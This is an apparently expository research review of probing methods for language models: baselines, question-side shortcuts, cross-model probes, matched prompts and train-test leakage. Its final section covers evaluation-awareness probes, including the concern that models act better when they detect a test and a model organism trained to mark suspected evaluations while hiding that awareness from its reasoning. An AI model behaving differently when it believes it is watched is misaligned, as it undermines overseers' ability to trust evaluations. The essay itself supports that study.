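The geography rows are for Llama-2-70B, and the Othello rows are for linear probes. The other scores without a unit are accuracies. The shares are calculated from unrounded scores.

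**Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations at the end of a place name to predict where the place is. Spelling alone reveals much about location, partly because some names include it, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The claim still held for the world and the United States, where the probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. It did not hold for New York City, where the floor was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score of 0.36 is inside that interval, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Borough names and numbers in the place names could explain both scores. For dates, the result depended on the type of event. The probes recovered 75% and 86% of the headroom for the release dates of entertainment, but only 21% and 54% for news headlines.

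Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of Othello games and probed it for the state of each square. An Othello move flips the opposing discs it traps, so the board depends on more than who played where. Garg's floor predicts each square from who last played there and how long ago, without computing flips, and is right 80% of the time. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares does worse. A nonlinear probe reaches 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

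Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe does much better if squares are labeled "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. This result held up, with 92% of the headroom recovered. The two sets of labels describe the same board and differ only in whose turn it is. Converting between them requires combining two cues, as in the rule about "refund" and "replacement", and a linear probe can't do that. The negative share for black and white squares is therefore little evidence about whether the model tracks the board.

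That negative share also comes from comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. When Garg used linear predictors for both, the floor fell to 0.76 and the share rose to −7%. Conditional probing led to the same conclusion. Adding activations to the record of who placed each disc lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for black and white squares but raised it by 18 points for "mine" and "theirs".

Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. Garg checked eleven datasets and found that a classifier using only the statements' wording was nearly useless on most of them. But it was right 97% and 99% of the time on statements that one number is smaller or larger than another, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on either of those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. Testing a probe on a different dataset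 is more informative, because the wording it learned no longer helps. Probes trained on the number comparisons correctly classified 97% of Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifier was at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities, some of them negated, did about as well on negated translations.

The probes did worse on other transfers. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the correct answer for the same numbers is reversed. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, roughly what one would expect if it had learned whether the first number is larger rather than whether the statement is true. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. The wording classifier's score is so far below chance that a share of the headroom has no meaning, so Garg compares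 the raw scores.

Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Classifiers based on word and letter counts did about as well, with accuracies of 92% to 98% against 94% to 98% for the probes. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, scored below these classifiers on all four attributes. The conversations came from language models playing users with given attributes, so the text was meant to reveal them. When Garg trained the word classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so they had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat-13B may still infer who its users are, but these accuracies aren't evidence that it does.

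### What the reference points leave to choice

The floor depends on which inputs the researcher declares simple. Garg tried three sets for the Othello board. The square's position and the number of moves gave a floor of 0.62, adding the last four moves gave 0.66, and adding who placed each disc gave 0.80. The same nonlinear probe recovered 72%, 68% and 45% of the headroom above these floors, respectively. No set is the correct one, because each accounts for a different shortcut. Garg recommends declaring the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors of increasing strength when there is no obvious choice.

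The problem is more serious for text. The letter sequences in a place name nearly always identify the place, so an ideal predictor could find the coordinates from them, and the floor as defined would equal the ceiling. The floors in the re-analysis are lower only because the predictors had to learn geography from the probe's training examples. Garg accepts this and describes the headroom as what the model adds through its knowledge or its computation. A second language model used as the predictor could draw on its own knowledge of where Paris is, which would raise the floor considerably. The 77% for world geography is therefore a lead only over predictors based on spelling.

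A ceiling that is too low exaggerates the probe's share, just as a floor that is too low does. Garg used linear predictors to estimate a ceiling of 0.63 for the simulated studies, and found that a linear probe with an *R*² of 0.60 recovered 95% of the headroom. Against the exact ceiling of 0.82, the same probe recovers only 73%. An estimated ceiling can even be lower than the probe's score. A linear predictor on the words "refund" and "replacement" cannot predict the shop model's answers at all, so the estimated ceiling is zero, even though a probe on the layer that combines the words predicts the answers perfectly. Researchers who predict a model's own answers don't need to estimate the ceiling this way, because they can run the model many times on each prompt and measure how much its answers vary.

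Hewitt and colleagues' method measures information only if the score is log loss, but most published probes report accuracy or AUROC, and equal differences in these scores can represent very different amounts of information. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, and a predictor that answers only "yes" or "no" is equally accurate on both, raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.03 bits of information per case, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.32 bits. The same holds for AUROC, which equals accuracy for such a predictor. A gain of 0.067 from a baseline of 0.705, like the one in Mishra and colleagues' study, therefore can't be compared with an equal gain from 0.90. But log loss penalizes overconfident predictions severely, so a probe trained on a few hundred prompts can rank prompts well and still appear to add nothing until the researcher recalibrates its probabilities.

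## Does the signal describe this model, or any model given the same question?

A probe can recover most of the headroom and still reveal little about the particular model it reads. Suppose a probe beats every word-based classifier at predicting whether a model will answer trivia questions correctly, but only by detecting which questions concern obscure people. A probe on almost any other language model could probably do the same. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call such information question-side, because it concerns the question and different models can share it. Only model-side information, which depends on the model that answers (for example, on whether it has learned the fact), can distinguish one model's answer from another's.

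### Predicting a model's errors without the model

Seo and colleagues study probes that predict, before a model answers a factual question, whether the answer will be wrong. Their Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, is the score a predictor can reach from the question alone. They pass each question through sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a small neural network on the resulting vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B will be right. The encoder has no access to Llama and has learned few facts, so the network must rely on things like the question's topic and type. They then train a network of the same design on Llama's activations and subtract the AQE from its score.

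One of their datasets is ParaRel, whose questions fall into 31 domains, such as people's fields of work. The encoder's AUROC on ParaRel was 0.83, and the probe's was 0.89. Llama's accuracy differs sharply between domains, so a classifier can often guess the outcome by recognizing the domain. The answer key causes part of this difference. For example, it accepts only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many correct answers are marked wrong for this reason, a classifier can learn to predict an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

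Seo and colleagues then tested both predictors on 16 domains absent from the training data. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. They made similar changes to other datasets, including Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, and Explain, a set of requests for free-form explanations of a person, place or work.

| Dataset and model | Test questions | Encoder | Probe | Difference | Share of the gap to 1 |
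|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, Llama-3-8B | Same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, Llama-3-8B | New domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| ParaRel, Llama-3-70B | Same domains | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 28% |
| ParaRel, Llama-3-70B | New domains | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 | 33% |
| Mintaka, Llama-3-8B | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, Llama-3-8B | New domains, fewer question types | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
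| Explain, Llama-3-8B | Same domains | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, Llama-3-8B | New domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

A few of the differences Seo and colleagues report do not match their scores, so the table's differences come from subtracting the scores. The last column divides each difference by 1 minus the encoder's AUROC.

In some datasets, the labels depend only on the question. SelfAware, a test of whether models know the limits of their knowledge, labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. Seo and colleagues point out that the label is the same whether a tiny model, a huge model or a person is answering. A probe can therefore get a perfect score using only information about the question.

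### Do the two shares add up?

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as the contribution of model-side information. This assumes that the contributions add up:

score(question-side and model-side) ≈ score(question-side) + score(model-side).

For AUROC, the formula makes sense only if it refers to the lead over chance, meaning the AUROC minus 0.5. We can test this version with their results. They also tried a predictor that uses only the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of its most likely first tokens when it must answer in one word. They regard this number as almost purely model-side, because a single number can hold little information about the question.

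On ParaRel's original domains, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.692 and the encoder had 0.826, which are 0.192 and 0.326 above chance. If these gains added up, a predictor with both would have an AUROC of 1.018, above the maximum of 1. A network given the activations and the confidence scores reached 0.890. On the new domains, adding the gains would give 0.807, and the same network reached 0.761. The two kinds of information overlap, probably because the model is more confident in the domains where it is usually right.

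The overlap makes the difference a poor measure of what the probe detects. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly and 10 of 100 history questions. A predictor that detects only the subject has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe that perfectly detects whether the model knows each answer has an AUROC of 1, so the difference is 0.10. Now suppose the model gets half the questions right in each subject. The subject-only predictor's AUROC falls to 0.50, so the difference grows to 0.50 even though the probe detects the same thing as before.

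Seo and colleagues found that the difference grew when they made the question less informative, and inferred that the probes then use more model-side information. On ParaRel, the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model doubled, but the share of the gap to a perfect score that the probe closed fell from 35% to 30%. On Mintaka, both figures barely changed. On Explain, both fell by more than half, which suggests that much of what that probe had learned was specific to its training domains. The results support the claim that the question alone explains much of the probes' success, but they do not show that the probes use more model-side information when the question is less informative.

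The difference can also overstate the model-side information. A small encoder may miss features of the question that any large language model might recognize, such as that a person is obscure or that the question requires two separate facts. Ruling this out requires a comparison with a second model that is about as capable as the first.

### Reading one model to predict another

In cross-model probing, researchers run the text given to model A through model B and train a probe on B's activations to predict what A does. If this probe predicts A's behavior as well as one trained on A's activations, the signal is not specific to A.

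Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this with five reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. On mathematics problems, they called a step important if the model needed it to reach the correct answer. To label the steps, they deleted as many as they could from each chain while the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five. They then used a probe to tell the important steps from the removable ones, so its labels describe steps in the reasoning, not the model's answers.

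The probes classified at least 80% of the steps correctly on both sets of problems, where chance was 50%. Word counts, sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned text encoder all did worse. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, was right at most 60% of the time, even when it read the whole chain. However, it had no training examples, while the probes had thousands.

Nikankin and colleagues then gave each model the chains that the others had written. For every pair of models, a probe on model B's activations predicted which steps were important to model A about as well as a probe on A's own activations did. The two probes also agreed on most individual steps. A probe on a randomly initialized network did worse, but still better than chance. The probes therefore picked up information that simpler text-based methods had missed, but it was not specific to the model that wrote the chain. When a probe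 beats a text classifier, it shows that the prediction takes more processing than the classifier does, but another model might do that processing just as well.

Two models can encode the same information differently. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues took activations from each model's second-to-last layer and trained a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They then applied the second model's probe, unchanged, to the converted activations. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent on the larger set of problems.

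| Activations from | GPT-OSS-20B's probe | DeepSeek-1.5B's probe | DeepSeek-7B's probe | DeepSeek-14B's probe | Olmo-3-7B's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 50.1 | 78.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.0 | 67.8 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 55.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 60.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 50.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

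Each probe was right 77% to 81% of the time on its own model and 50% to 69% of the time on converted activations, with the best transfer among the three DeepSeek models, which belong to one family. The models may encode importance differently, or, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, the maps may have lost the relevant part of the activations. The converted activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the real ones, but a map can achieve that by reproducing the largest components, even if it distorts the small ones that a probe uses. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a model-specific signal than it seems, and it doesn't conflict with the success of probes trained directly on B's activations.

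Probes may transfer between closely related models without a map. Tsatsos also applied each probe for harmful requests, unchanged, to two successors of the model it was trained on, one that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between a model and its successor. A 30° rotation on its own would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation along the probe's direction, and the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is useful for monitoring a series of models, but it isn't evidence that the probes detect anything specific to each model, because the labels are the same for all of them.

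Cross-model probing has a similar weakness when the two models nearly always behave the same way. If models A and B succeed and fail on the same questions 90% of the time, a probe that perfectly predicts whether B will succeed is also right about A 90% of the time. The other 10% of questions are far more informative, because the same probe is always wrong about A on them.

### Is the model special, or just a better reader?

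In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues used a version of this comparison to test whether models can predict their own behavior. They fine-tuned one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second model did. They took this as evidence that the first model had access to information about itself that its recorded behavior did not reveal.

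*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to such comparisons. Two models with different training data or architectures may differ in ways that make one the better predictor, even if neither has special access to itself. The objection also applies to probes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a probe on the large model that wrote the responses beat one on a much smaller model, but the larger model's activations might be better for predicting almost anything.

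Testing in both directions helps to separate these explanations. Suppose probes on a large model and a small one have the following AUROCs:

| Activations from | Predicting the large model | Predicting the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Small model | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The large model's activations predict its own behavior better than the small model's activations do, by 0.14. They also predict the small model's behavior better than the small model's own activations do, by 0.06, even though they come from a different model. The large model's advantage is therefore 0.08 larger when it predicts itself. If the effects of activation quality and of how predictable each model is simply add, that 0.08 is the benefit of predicting a model from its own activations, summed over the two models.

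Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, use the same logic with five models. One model writes sentences and, after each one, receives a score computed from the activations of a "subject" model that reads the sentence. The writer, which may or may not be the subject itself, has to push the score up or down. From the pairs in which writer and subject differ, Baldelli and colleagues estimate how skilled each writer is and how easily each subject's scores move, then test whether any model moves its own scores more than these estimates predict. On a scale where ordinary sentences span about 100 points, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in 20 turns and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Both moved other subjects' scores by similar amounts, and no model had a significant advantage on its own activations.

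The study also has a way of removing what a reader could get from the words. Baldelli and colleagues wanted scores that would be hard to guess from a sentence, so they based 12 of the 42 on the part of the activations that a separate text encoder cannot reconstruct. For each of 20,000 sentences, they took the subject's average activation *h* and the encoder's vector *e*, then fitted a matrix *M* that predicts *h* from *e*. The residual is

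*r* = *h* − *M e*.

Each of the 12 scores measures how well a sentence's activations align with one direction in which these residuals vary. There are six directions at each of two depths in the network. Two are the directions along which the residuals vary most, and four are random combinations of the leading directions.

A probe trained on such residuals could test whether the activations still predict the model's answer without the part that a sentence embedding explains. But *M* is linear, so *r* can still contain anything that depends nonlinearly on the embedding, and a richer encoder might explain more. The subtraction can also remove too much. If a model refuses all questions on one topic, the subtraction may remove the refusal signal along with the topic, just as removing the benchmark's effect left Sahoo and colleagues' probe with almost nothing to use. The residual also may not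 be specific to the subject model, since another language model could represent the same things. Baldelli and colleagues average their main results over all 42 scores, so these results do not show whether the residual directions were harder for outside writers to move.

### Same prompts, different weights

The clearest way to rule out the question as the source of the signal is to keep the questions the same and change the model. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model, training copy A to refuse medical questions and answer legal ones, and copy B to do the opposite. Both copies receive the same 400 prompts, half medical and half legal.

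| Prompts | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 medical | refuses | answers |
| 200 legal | answers | refuses |

A predictor that sees only the prompt, and does not know which copy will answer, must make the same prediction for both. For every prompt, that prediction is right about one copy and wrong about the other, so the predictor is right in exactly 400 of the 800 cases, or 50%. Its AUROC is also 0.5, because each score it gives belongs to one refusal and one answer. This holds even if the predictor is a language model far more capable than the two copies. The prompt holds zero bits of information about the pooled answers, while the activations can hold a full bit because they also depend on the weights.

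The limit is higher if the copies disagree on only some prompts. If they give opposite answers to a fraction *d* of the prompts, a predictor that makes the same prediction for both copies can be right in at most 1 − *d*/2 of cases, which is 85% for copies that disagree on 30% of prompts.

The limit disappears if the researcher trains a separate text classifier for each copy. Copy A's rule is simple, so a classifier trained only on its answers can reach 100% accuracy, and so can one trained only on copy B's. A probe trained and tested on copy A can also reach 100%, but it may have learned only to recognize medical questions.

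Applying that probe to copy B without retraining it can show which signal the probe learned. If it detects medical questions, it will wrongly predict that copy B refuses them, and its accuracy will be 0%. If it detects a refusal signal that the two copies share, its accuracy will stay close to 100%. If fine-tuning has moved the signal to a different direction, accuracy may fall towards 50%, which would not settle which signal the probe learned. Tsatsos's results suggest that a probe can still work after a moderate rotation of the signal's direction.

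Training one probe on both copies' activations brings a different risk, because fine-tuning may leave a trace that identifies the copy. The probe could combine that trace with the topic to predict whether the copy will refuse. A linear probe cannot do this if the activations contain only the topic and the copy's identity as separate signals, for the same reason that it could not combine "refund" and "replacement", but a nonlinear probe could do it perfectly. Testing the probe on a third copy with its own pattern of refusals guards against this.

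Fine-tuning also lets a researcher check where the difference arises. If the researcher changes only the weights after layer 10, the two copies have identical activations at layer 10. Any probe trained there on the pooled cases will score exactly 50%, even if a probe trained there on one copy scores 100%. A higher score on the pooled cases would mean there is a mistake in the experiment.

For existing models, a researcher can collect questions that one model answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. The set needs equal numbers of questions that each model gets right. Suppose the stronger model is right on 80 of 100 such questions. A probe that only detects which model the activations came from, and always predicts success for the stronger model and failure for the weaker one, will be right 80% of the time. With 20 questions that only the stronger model gets right and 20 that only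 the weaker one does, it would be right 50% of the time.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists also ask how a forecast comes about. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would take both.

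Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is computed. On this view, you should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast by modeling that procedure.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that a predictor need not model you at all. It might know only that you are Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English take both. It would then make the same forecast for every Scot, just as a prompt-only predictor makes the same forecast for both copies. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes, so it fails to give its intended answer in many versions of the problem. He also sees no clear point at which a crude forecast becomes a run of your decision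 procedure.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), another philosopher, objects to functional decision theory even when the procedure is shared. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and whose father followed the theory when he faced the same choice. Under the theory, the man should have children because otherwise he would probably not exist, even though his choice cannot affect whether he was born.

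## How can prompts be matched so that surface features do not give away the answer?

A researcher with only one model can match prompts by choosing or writing them so that a surface feature occurs equally often with each of the model's answers. A probe that relies on that feature alone will then score at chance. Giving the same prompts to two models rules out the prompt as an explanation, but it requires a second model that behaves differently.

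### Changing one fact

Suppose a model reads that a shop takes back kettles but not lamps, and that Anna bought a kettle and Ben bought a lamp. Asked whether the shop will take back Anna's purchase, the model answers "yes". A researcher then swaps "kettle" and "lamp" in the sentence about Anna and Ben, and the model answers "no".

The two prompts are a minimal pair, which differ only in one fact that decides the answer. They have the same topic, length, format and even the same words, so none of these can explain why a probe is right about both. A TF-IDF classifier on single words gives both prompts the same score, so it is right about only one of them.

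A classifier that also counts word pairs can tell the prompts apart, because only the first prompt contains "kettle and". The researcher can remove this cue by asking about Ben as well.

| Who bought the kettle | Whose purchase the question concerns | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | yes |
| Anna | Ben | no |
| Ben | Anna | no |
| Ben | Ben | yes |

The pattern is the same as with "refund" and "replacement", so a linear classifier on these cues has an AUROC of 0.5. Only a predictor that combines who bought what with who wants to return it can do better.

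The labels must come from the model's behavior, not from the facts in the prompt. If the model answers "yes" to all four prompts, its decision stays the same even though the correct answer changes, so a probe that tracks the decision should give the same output each time. If the model samples its answers, the researcher should compare how often it answers "yes" to each prompt over many runs.

### Reordering the options

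In multiple-choice questions, an option's letter depends on its position in the list. If the model usually chooses (A), a probe can score well by always predicting (A). Counterbalancing means presenting each question with its options in several orders, so that every option appears equally often in every position. In Ashok and May's question about osteoclasts, "resorb bone" would be (A) in one version and (B) in the other. If the model chooses the same option in both versions, its letter changes, so a probe must follow the option's content to predict the letter both times. With four options, four orders are enough to put each option in each position once.

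Counterbalancing equalizes how often each letter is correct, but not how often the model chooses it. A model that prefers (A) might still choose it 40% of the time, so always guessing (A) would predict its choice 40% of the time instead of 25%. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, therefore tried 32 prompt formats, which combined four instructions, two answer formats and four kinds of option symbol. They kept the format that produced the most balanced choices and showed each question with its options in several orders.

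Order can also make results misleading when a probe compares two texts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier error in which a scorer learned to prefer whichever candidate came first. The test always put the better candidate first, which inflated the result. Scoring every pair in both orders removed the error.

### Crossing content with format

The two classes of prompts often come from different sources and differ in many ways. Suppose a researcher takes harmful requests from a safety benchmark, all written as bare commands, and harmless requests from chat logs, all written as casual questions. The model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. A probe trained on these prompts predicts the refusals with 95% accuracy, but it could be detecting either the purpose of a request or its format.

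The researcher rewrites some harmful requests as casual questions and some harmless ones as commands, then checks that the model still refuses only the harmful ones. The table shows how many refusals the probe predicts for 100 new prompts of each kind.

| Predicted refusals out of 100 | Command | Casual question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (model refuses) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (model answers) | 95 | 5 |

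The original dataset contained only the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, which holds the harmful commands and harmless questions. The probe classifies 95 of each correctly, or 95% of those 200 prompts. On the whole table it classifies 95 + 5 + 5 + 95 = 200 of 400 prompts correctly, which is chance, because it detects the prompt's format.

Real probes can fall between the extremes. Suppose another probe predicts a refusal for 98 harmful commands, 60 harmful questions, 40 harmless commands and 2 harmless questions. Its accuracy is 98% on the diagonal and 79% on the whole table. Its rate of predicted refusals changes by 58 points when we change only the purpose and by 38 when we change only the format. The table shows how much the probe relies on purpose and how much on format, which the score on the original dataset could not show.

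### Comparing prompts within one topic

When rewriting prompts is impractical, a researcher can limit the comparison to prompts that already share a feature. The model from the previous section answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly and 10 of 100 history questions. The AUROC compares each of its 100 correct answers with each of its 100 wrong ones, for 10,000 pairs. Only 1,800 of those pairs come from the same subject, 900 in geography and 900 in history. A probe that detects only the subject scores 0.90 because it ranks almost all of the other 8,200 pairs correctly.

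On the 1,800 pairs from the same subject, this probe gives both questions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same comparison works for prompts from one template, dataset or period, and it rules out any feature that is constant within the group as an explanation. Kazei made this kind of comparison by testing on recent events alone, and the refusal probe still predicted better than the text did.

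Matching by subject discards 82% of the comparisons in this example, and a subject in which the model always succeeds or always fails provides no comparisons. A probe could still exploit finer divisions within a subject, such as the one between questions about capitals and questions about rivers.

### Keeping variants of a prompt together

Minimal pairs, reordered options and rewritten prompts produce groups of nearly identical prompts. If a random split puts members of the same group in both the training and test sets, the probe can recognize the prompt instead of detecting the property. This can raise or lower the score, depending on the labels.

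Splitting matched prompts between the training and test sets lowers a probe's score when the prompts have opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts in which only one prompt contained a conflict. With a random split, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because each test prompt closely resembled a training prompt with the opposite label. Keeping both prompts of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

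*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports one inflated and one deflated score for probes that predict which of two replies people prefer. One probe received the difference between the activations for the two replies, once as it was and once with the sign reversed. Any probe of this design that is right about a difference is also right about its reverse, so the random split inflated its score, which was 84.5%. Another probe scored single replies, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. It tended to give a reply its partner's label, which is the opposite of the correct one, and scored 21.75%.

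Prompts can also be related without being copies. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a dataset contained several questions about each scientist. With a random split, a small neural network probe scored 0.86 to 0.90 at predicting whether answers were correct, across three models. When all questions about a scientist were kept on the same side of the split, it scored 0.68 to 0.77. Another type of probe lost less than 0.03, so the size of the drop depends on what the probe can memorize.

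The remedy is to assign whole groups to the training or test set and then check that no group occurs in both. Error bars also need to account for these groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions rather than single answers for its error bars, because several answers to one question are not independent evidence.

### Testing on the model's mistakes

Matching the wording of prompts does not separate the model's answer from the correct one, because the two are the same whenever the model is right. In the earlier example, where a model gets 900 of 1,000 two-option questions right, a probe that reads only the correct answer mispredicts the model's choice on all 100 questions the model gets wrong. A probe that reads the model's choice does not, so researchers should report the score on those 100 questions separately.

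Park and colleagues trained two linear probes on the same activations, at the last token of an opening such as "The correct answer is (". They trained the knowledge probe to predict the correct option and the prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B with its knowledge probe on four of their eleven sets of questions.

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Probe and model choose the same option |
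|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 59.2% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| ARC (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% |

The TruthfulQA figures imply that the knowledge probe picked the correct option on 45% to 66% of the questions Llama got wrong. On ARC, the knowledge probe's answer nearly always matched the model's, so a high score there could not show which of the two answers a probe reads.

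Park and colleagues conclude that the models encode knowledge that they fail to use. On BBQ, part of the probes' lead may have another explanation. The correct answer to about half of BBQ questions is "undetermined", but Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the answer key can learn that "undetermined" is often correct. A text classifier trained on the same key could learn this too, so it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

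The prediction probes were more accurate than the knowledge probes, often exceeding 90%. On TruthfulQA, a prediction probe with 90% accuracy would have to be right on at least 77% of the questions that Llama got wrong, so it could not just be reading the correct answer. The model names its option immediately after this token, so high accuracy in the last layers is almost inevitable, and the earlier layers are more informative. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe improved steadily from layer to layer, while the prediction probe lagged at first and then improved sharply.

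Park and colleagues also shifted Llama's activations so that the prediction probe's scores followed an amplified version of the knowledge probe's scores. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, so the prediction probe's directions affect the model's choice. But the result does not show that the signal is specific to Llama, since another model may fall for the same misconceptions.

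### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model is evaluation-aware when it represents that it is being tested. This worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness by training probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary users' messages, but the two differ in almost every respect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts on which several studies had tested their probes. A classifier using only word counts separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "choices" for one class and "write" and "me" for the other.

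In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed the source of a prompt (a benchmark or a user) with its format (a benchmark question or casual conversation) in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the four kinds of prompt were the usual contrast, benchmark questions and users' messages. For the third, a language model rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions, for example with four options. The fourth was the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark, which look like casual conversation. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on the usual contrast and the paired probe on all four kinds.

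| Share of prompts that the probe classifies as a test | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (test) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues (test) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages (ordinary use) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions (ordinary use) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe correctly classifies more than 99% of the prompts in the usual contrast, but only about 51% across the four kinds of prompt, weighted equally. Its predictions change by about 97 points with the format and by 2 with the context. When the rewriting gave users' messages an academic tone but no rigid layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it responds to layout rather than formality.

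Devbunova concludes that the paired probe has learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. The experiment does not establish this, because the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. A linear probe can usually assign any labels to four distinct clusters, as it could with the 50 templates. The paired probe classified every opening line as a test, although an ordinary line of dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect one. It classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. Recognizing the four sources would explain these results. A stricter experiment would leave a whole source of each kind out of the training data.

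Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided training on the confounded sources by using 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the average activation for one framing from the average for the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lie along it. In six models with up to 49 billion parameters, the direction at the best layer separated MASK, an honesty benchmark, from users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions stayed near 0.5.

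The pairs are matched, but Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of test prompts, the benchmark and the users' messages, differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these features because the pairs hold them fixed. Matching the pairs reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the words "AI evaluator" may shift the activations toward formal or technical text in general, and this alone could separate the two test sets. At some layers the AUROC fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models.

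The direction was also a poor predictor of what the models would do. A language model rated how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test, and the correlation between this rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. However, at least 93.9% of each model's replies received the lowest rating, which left little variation to predict. Steering along the direction raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered.

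Both experiments take their labels from the source of the prompt, which does not show whether the model recognized a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to reveal this by fine-tuning it on invented documents about models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model not to mention tests in its reasoning. Whether the symbol appears then serves as the label for each prompt, and researchers can try to predict it from activations before the model writes anything.

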